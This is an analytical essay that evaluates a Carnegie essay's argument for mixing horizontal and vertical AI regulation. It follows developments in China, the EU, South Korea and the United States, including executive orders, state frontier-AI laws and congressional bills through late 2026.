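Much of the trouble came from the shared registry. O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan expected common tools to reduce the burden on regulators and make regulation more predictable for businesses. The registry did spare officials from inventing a new filing system for each rule, but they then added a second procedure for generative AI, and lawyers began to speak of a "dual registration system". A horizontal tool saves companies work only if regulators keep it uniform, and China's regulators had reasons not to, because chatbots raised concerns that shopping feeds did not.

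China largely caught up with the United States in AI over four years in which it had, in Sheehan's view, the world's most burdensome AI regulations. He writes that regulation "didn't cause" this and gives more weight to researchers, capital and computing power. He adds that American companies have since regained some of their lead. China's record shows that a country can have demanding rules and strong AI companies at once. It doesn't establish that the rules did little harm, because we can't tell how the industry would have done without them, and comparisons of leading models leave out the companies that dropped generative AI.

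### The promised AI Law

O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan thought China's narrow AI rules might become building blocks for a broader law, as its internet rules had. For much of the 2000s and early 2010s, Chinese ministries governed the internet through narrow regulations. The 2017 Cybersecurity Law then drew on those regulations to create a wider framework.

AI regulation seemed to be following the same course when the State Council, China's cabinet, announced in June 2023 that it would begin preparing a draft Artificial Intelligence Law that year. Sheehan wrote the next month that a draft could appear in late 2023 or 2024, and that revisions could take another six to eighteen months.

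That timetable slipped. In March 2025 the legislature's standing committee promised only to strengthen "legislative research" on AI, according to Global Times' *Enhanced regulations set to propel China’s AI boom in global race* (2025). A few weeks later Zhou Guangquan, a senior official of the legislature, saw no urgent need for a comprehensive law and was reluctant to borrow the EU's risk-based approach, according to MLex's *China's legislature weighs AI regulation, cites need for research, gradual approach* (2025).

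Official interest revived in 2026. In March the justice minister promised to speed up research on AI legislation (Xinhua, *Minister*, 2026), and by May the ministry had put a comprehensive law on its agenda (MLex, *China's justice ministry, top court step up AI legislative push*, 2026). On 31 July a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said the government would accelerate work on the AI Law (IT之家, *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程*, 2026). Wang Ruomeng, another commission official, promised on 3 November to speed up "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation. The next day, Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted that China still had no national law devoted to AI.

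So the essay's suggestion remains possible, but Sheehan's more specific forecast was wrong about the timing. The precedent suggested that a comprehensive law could take a long time, since ministries had regulated the internet piecemeal for more than a decade before the Cybersecurity Law. Some Chinese scholars now recommend something very like the building-block route. In China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), Zhi Zhenfeng and Dai Xin favour targeted rules first and a comprehensive law once conditions allow. They would eventually move the provisions on algorithm registration and security assessment into higher-level legislation to give them more legal force.

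China may also need an AI Law less urgently than the essay's comparison implies, because its narrow rules are already based on broader laws. All three of the main algorithm rules cite the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law as their basis, and the generative AI rule takes most of its penalties from laws of this kind. Legislators have also drafted AI provisions for the Cybersecurity Law itself, according to Yicai Global's *China to Update Cybersecurity Law to Keep Pace With AI Boom*. A comprehensive law would not end narrow rules, either. In the same November speech, Wang promised further legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and particular applications of AI.

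## What the authors advise other governments, including the United States

O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan wrote mainly for countries that had not yet chosen a design. Their central argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A purely horizontal law cannot set meaningfully specific requirements for every use of AI.
2. A collection of unconnected vertical rules will probably be costly and confusing for regulators and companies.
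3. Each design can borrow a remedy from the other. A horizontal law can leave details to sectoral regulators, standards bodies or courts, and vertical rules can share tools such as a registry.
4. Therefore, the most effective approaches mix the two.

### How much the argument rules out

The first premise is close to true by definition. A law that covers hiring, surgery and news feeds in the same words can't also state what each one needs, and a law with a separate chapter for each is no longer purely horizontal. The remedy is also hard to avoid, because the authors count courts among the bodies that can supply the details, and courts apply every general law to particular cases. By that measure nobody has ever passed a purely horizontal law, so a warning against passing one has little practical use.

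The second premise could be false. Separate rules add to a company's costs mainly when several apply to it. A hospital and a mortgage lender might each face only one AI rule, written by a regulator they already deal with. The costs add up for companies that run many kinds of algorithm, as China's large platforms do, and for developers whose models serve many industries.

The third premise matters most in practice, and the record since 2023 is mixed. The EU left its details to standards bodies and then had to wait for them, while China built a shared registry and then added a second procedure for chatbots. These problems show that a mixed system can fail where its two parts connect. They don't show that borrowing was a mistake, since European legislators were unlikely to have written a good accuracy test for CV-sorting software any faster.

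The argument still rules out writing technical thresholds for all uses of AI into one statute, or letting every ministry build its own filing system. This is useful advice about errors to avoid, but it doesn't show that one mixture works better than another, and the EU and China both satisfy it.

### Which design suits which government

O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan's more useful advice depends on a government's own institutions. They tell governments to ask how nimble or gridlocked their legislature is, and how powerful and coordinated their sectoral regulators are.

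A horizontal law is predictable for businesses, lets a government concentrate limited resources on problems that recur across applications, such as opacity, and covers uses of AI that overworked regulators might miss. To get these benefits, a country needs a legislature that can amend the law as technology changes. It also needs the standards bodies or others who write the details to resist industry capture.

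Vertical rules let governments deal with an existing harm without first finding a solution that suits every use of AI. But agencies have to coordinate, or each department will start from nothing when it faces its own AI problem. Agencies also need money and technical staff, because companies will otherwise outmatch them.

This advice is fairly clear that a country with an able legislature and weak agencies should lean horizontal, and that one with a gridlocked legislature and strong agencies should lean vertical. It is much less helpful to a country where both are weak. By the authors' reasoning, a horizontal law would fill the gaps that weak regulators leave, but the same regulators might have to work out what the law requires in their sectors. Gridlock does not always favour vertical regulation either, because if agencies lack the power to make rules on their own, the legislature has to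 pass each narrow rule separately.

South Korea seems to meet the first condition for a horizontal law, a legislature that is able to act. Its National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, less than two weeks after impeaching the president over his declaration of martial law. The Act, which took effect in January 2026, is a broad law with special duties for "high-impact" AI in listed areas such as health care, hiring and loan decisions, and the government can add areas by presidential decree. It also mixes the horizontal and vertical designs, because a company that has taken equivalent measures under another law, such as one on medical devices, can count them towards its duties under the Act.

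The capture condition is harder to apply to Korea. Much of the detail comes from decrees and guidelines that are largely the responsibility of the Ministry of Science and ICT, which also has the job of promoting the AI industry. Companies don't need to dominate a standards committee if the regulator already shares their aims. The essay's example of capture is industry-dominated standards bodies, which would not lead a reader to look for it in a ministry, though the ministry's two roles are not evidence that capture has happened in Korea.

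The advice also leaves most of the contested choices open. Korea's Act and the EU's AI Act are both horizontal laws with vertical elements, but Korea's maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, a tiny fraction of the EU maximum. The essay's conditions don't determine how severe a law should be, which uses it should list, or whether Korea, which has capable ministries as well as an able legislature, should have chosen narrow rules instead.

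### Two cases and two political systems

Comparing the EU and China can't show which of their differences produced a given result. There are only two cases, and they differ in regulatory design and in almost everything else that could affect regulation, including who may make rules, what the rules are for, and whether companies can challenge them in court. The word "experiments" in the essay's title is too strong, since no one held these other conditions constant.

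China's narrow AI rules appeared much faster than the EU's AI Act, but they needed no vote in the legislature, and narrow laws are not especially quick in Europe. The EU adopted the Platform Work Directive in October 2024, nearly three years after the Commission proposed it in December 2021, and the AI Act took only slightly longer. China's legislature passed a broad law on personal information in August 2021, ten months after publishing the first draft. These comparisons suggest that the political system explains more of the difference in speed than the design of the rules does, although China's stalled AI Law shows that its broad laws can also be slow.

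In a personal blog post, *Exploring Global AI Governance*, Brandizzi goes further and argues that the EU could not adopt China's reactive, vertical model. He thinks 27 member states with different laws would produce confusion, whereas a centralised government can act quickly and enforce rules uniformly. The Platform Work Directive shows that the EU can make narrow rules, but member states have to write a directive into their own laws, so his worry about inconsistency has some basis.

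The best reply is that the essay's main claims don't depend on comparing the EU with China. The EU case alone shows that a duty of "appropriate" accuracy leaves someone else to define "appropriate", and the Chinese case alone shows that a shared registry saves officials from inventing a new one. O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan also take a country's political structure into account in their advice. This reply defends their account of what each design needs, but it does much less to defend any claim that one design is faster, cheaper or more predictable, because such a claim has to separate the effects of the design from those of the government that uses it.

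### The American mixture

In 2023, the United States had neither a broad AI law nor a planned series of narrow ones. The Carnegie Endowment essay describes its policy as a "unique blend" of horizontal and vertical elements. Presidents issued general principles, and agencies were supposed to turn them into rules for their own sectors. Donald Trump's first administration had done this with guidance on AI regulation, and Joe Biden's with the 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The authors warn that unless agencies are given resources and pressed to act, the principles might not lead to any binding regulation.

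Three months later, Pouget and O'Shaughnessy (2023) gave some evidence for this warning in *Reconciling the U.S. Approach to AI*. The White House office that wrote the Blueprint had no regulatory power, and the document carried a disclaimer that it was not official policy. The president's budget office was more than a year late with guidance that Congress had required in 2020 on the government's own use of AI. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces laws against job discrimination, was doing more, but it had begun its AI work before the Blueprint, so it is hard to credit the Blueprint's principles for that work.

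Congress had funded AI research and guidance but left private companies' use of AI mostly unregulated, so agencies could act only under their existing powers. Pouget and O'Shaughnessy thought a comprehensive law unlikely because each party controlled one chamber of Congress and neither much wanted such a law. They saw better chances for narrow laws on subjects such as privacy or protecting children online.

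### A voluntary framework in state law

In January 2023, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurements and technical standards, published its AI Risk Management Framework, a set of voluntary practices for finding and reducing the risks of an AI system. NIST encourages companies to use only the parts that suit them. O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan saw the framework as similar to the horizontal tools that could support future vertical rules. NIST's 2014 cybersecurity framework is a precedent. Pouget and O'Shaughnessy note that later executive orders and legislation referred to it.

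The suggestion was good, although states took it up before Congress did. Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination, as first enacted, used the NIST framework as a benchmark for companies' risk management and as part of a legal defence. A 2025 Texas law offers a defence to companies that discover a violation themselves and substantially comply with NIST's companion guide for generative AI. In both states a voluntary document gained legal effect without becoming compulsory, much as a harmonised standard does in the EU.

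But NIST did not write the framework to serve as a legal defence. Companies can pick the parts they want, so a court may struggle to decide whether a company has complied. Borrowing the framework saves states work, but it also lets federal officials change the defence without a state vote, because both laws refer to the latest version. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework.

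### What the next administration reversed

In October 2023, after both Carnegie pieces appeared, Biden signed an executive order on AI. One provision used emergency production powers to make developers of the most powerful models report safety test results to the government. Trump revoked the order less than fifteen months later, on his first day back in office, in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). He also revoked Biden's February 2023 order on racial equity, which Pouget and O'Shaughnessy had cited as an example of how the Blueprint's ideas could become binding instructions.

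Three days later, the White House issued *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's AI order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. Pouget and O'Shaughnessy had stressed the continuity between the two parties, pointing out that Biden had not repealed Trump's earlier AI orders, but Trump revoked Biden's order. The two writers were more accurate in saying that agency staff may put off work they expect the next president to discard.

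The essay's example of a policy reversal concerns credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application has to give the applicant specific reasons, which is difficult if the decision came from a model that combines hundreds of variables. Staff at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which supervises how lenders apply this duty, took a hands-off approach to lenders' algorithms under Trump and a stricter one under Biden, according to Pouget and O'Shaughnessy. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB took the stricter view, telling lenders that using a complex algorithm did not excuse them from giving specific reasons. In a second circular, it warned them against simply ticking the nearest reason on its sample form.

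The policy has since reversed again. The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with one on algorithmic scores for hiring, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. The bureau called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" but decided not to enforce or rely on the guidance, according to America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*.

This strongly supports the essay's warning, though O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan were wrong to write that the "explanation requirements" had been reversed. Congress put the basic requirement in a statute, so neither administration could remove it. The bureau changed how it interpreted the requirement and how firmly it meant to enforce it. Lenders must still give applicants reasons, and the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC 2025) advises lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court. A vertical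 rule in a statute is evidently harder to undo than one in agency guidance, but a gridlocked legislature can rarely pass one.

### States act and Washington objects

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), according to the American Enterprise Institute's report *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. California's law, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. It sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. It is vertical by the essay's definition because it covers one type of AI.

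Trump responded on 11 December 2025 by signing *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, an executive order that criticizes "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes". This resembles O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan's warning about vertical rules, but they were concerned about rules that differ between applications, while the order is about rules that differ between states. Common tools and better coordination between agencies can help with differences between applications but can do little about differences between states, because state legislatures don't answer to a federal coordinator. O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan don't mention state laws, which is a serious gap in their account of a federal country.

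Because a president can't repeal state laws by executive order, Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He told the commerce secretary to identify the most burdensome laws and withhold some broadband money from the states that have them. He also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws. That standard would be a horizontal tool in the essay's sense, but a later commission could undo it. The Justice Department has since joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against Colorado's law, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

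The order also called for a federal statute that would replace conflicting state laws but leave states free to act on child safety and their own use of AI. The order puts pressure on states, but their laws stay in force until Congress passes such a statute or a court strikes them down.

### Testing by agreement

By mid-2026 the White House had become more worried about frontier models' capabilities, particularly in hacking. Its order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. Developers may then give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners". This deadline is earlier than the public release Sheehan described, since trusted partners get a model before the public does. The order states that nothing in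 this part authorises a mandatory licence.

Sheehan wanted the government to expand voluntary testing of AI models so that American regulators could gain the direct experience that Chinese regulators have. He noted that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already had skilled staff who tested models with OpenAI and Anthropic. Such testing can help meet the essay's condition that regulators have technical expertise, but it gives them no power to act on what they learn, and developers can decline to take part.

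The government has kept to this approach. AI executives signed a safety accord with Trump on 29 September (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The most forceful federal action relied on an old power. In October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on recent security incidents (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

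### What Congress has passed

By early December 2026, Congress had passed a narrow AI law but still no comprehensive one. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Pouget and O'Shaughnessy were therefore right on both counts. Their explanation has held up less well, because Republicans controlled both chambers and the presidency from January 2025 and still passed no broad law. Weak support for regulation was evidently a bigger obstacle than divided control of government.

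That appetite has grown, and members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026 (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). A bipartisan House draft would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). Senate negotiators also wanted to override state laws, but they wanted to go further by imposing a duty of care on AI companies and letting the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Republican senators blocked attempts in September to fast-track two other safety bills.

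Democrats won both chambers in November, and more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, nevertheless thought it was unclear what any legislation would look like and that states might move faster. The Republican president can also veto the new majority's bills.

Congress may lack the staff and expertise to follow the essay's advice, even if it wants to. *Congressional Staffing Is the Biggest Tech Policy Problem No One Talks About* (Lenhart, 2026) reports that congressional committees employ just over half as many staff as at their peak in the early 1990s. Lenhart argues that the shortage of experts leads to narrow bills, and that lobbyists heavily influence or even write many of them. O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan worried that industry would capture the bodies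 that fill in a law's details, but in Washington companies can shape the law itself before Congress delegates those details.
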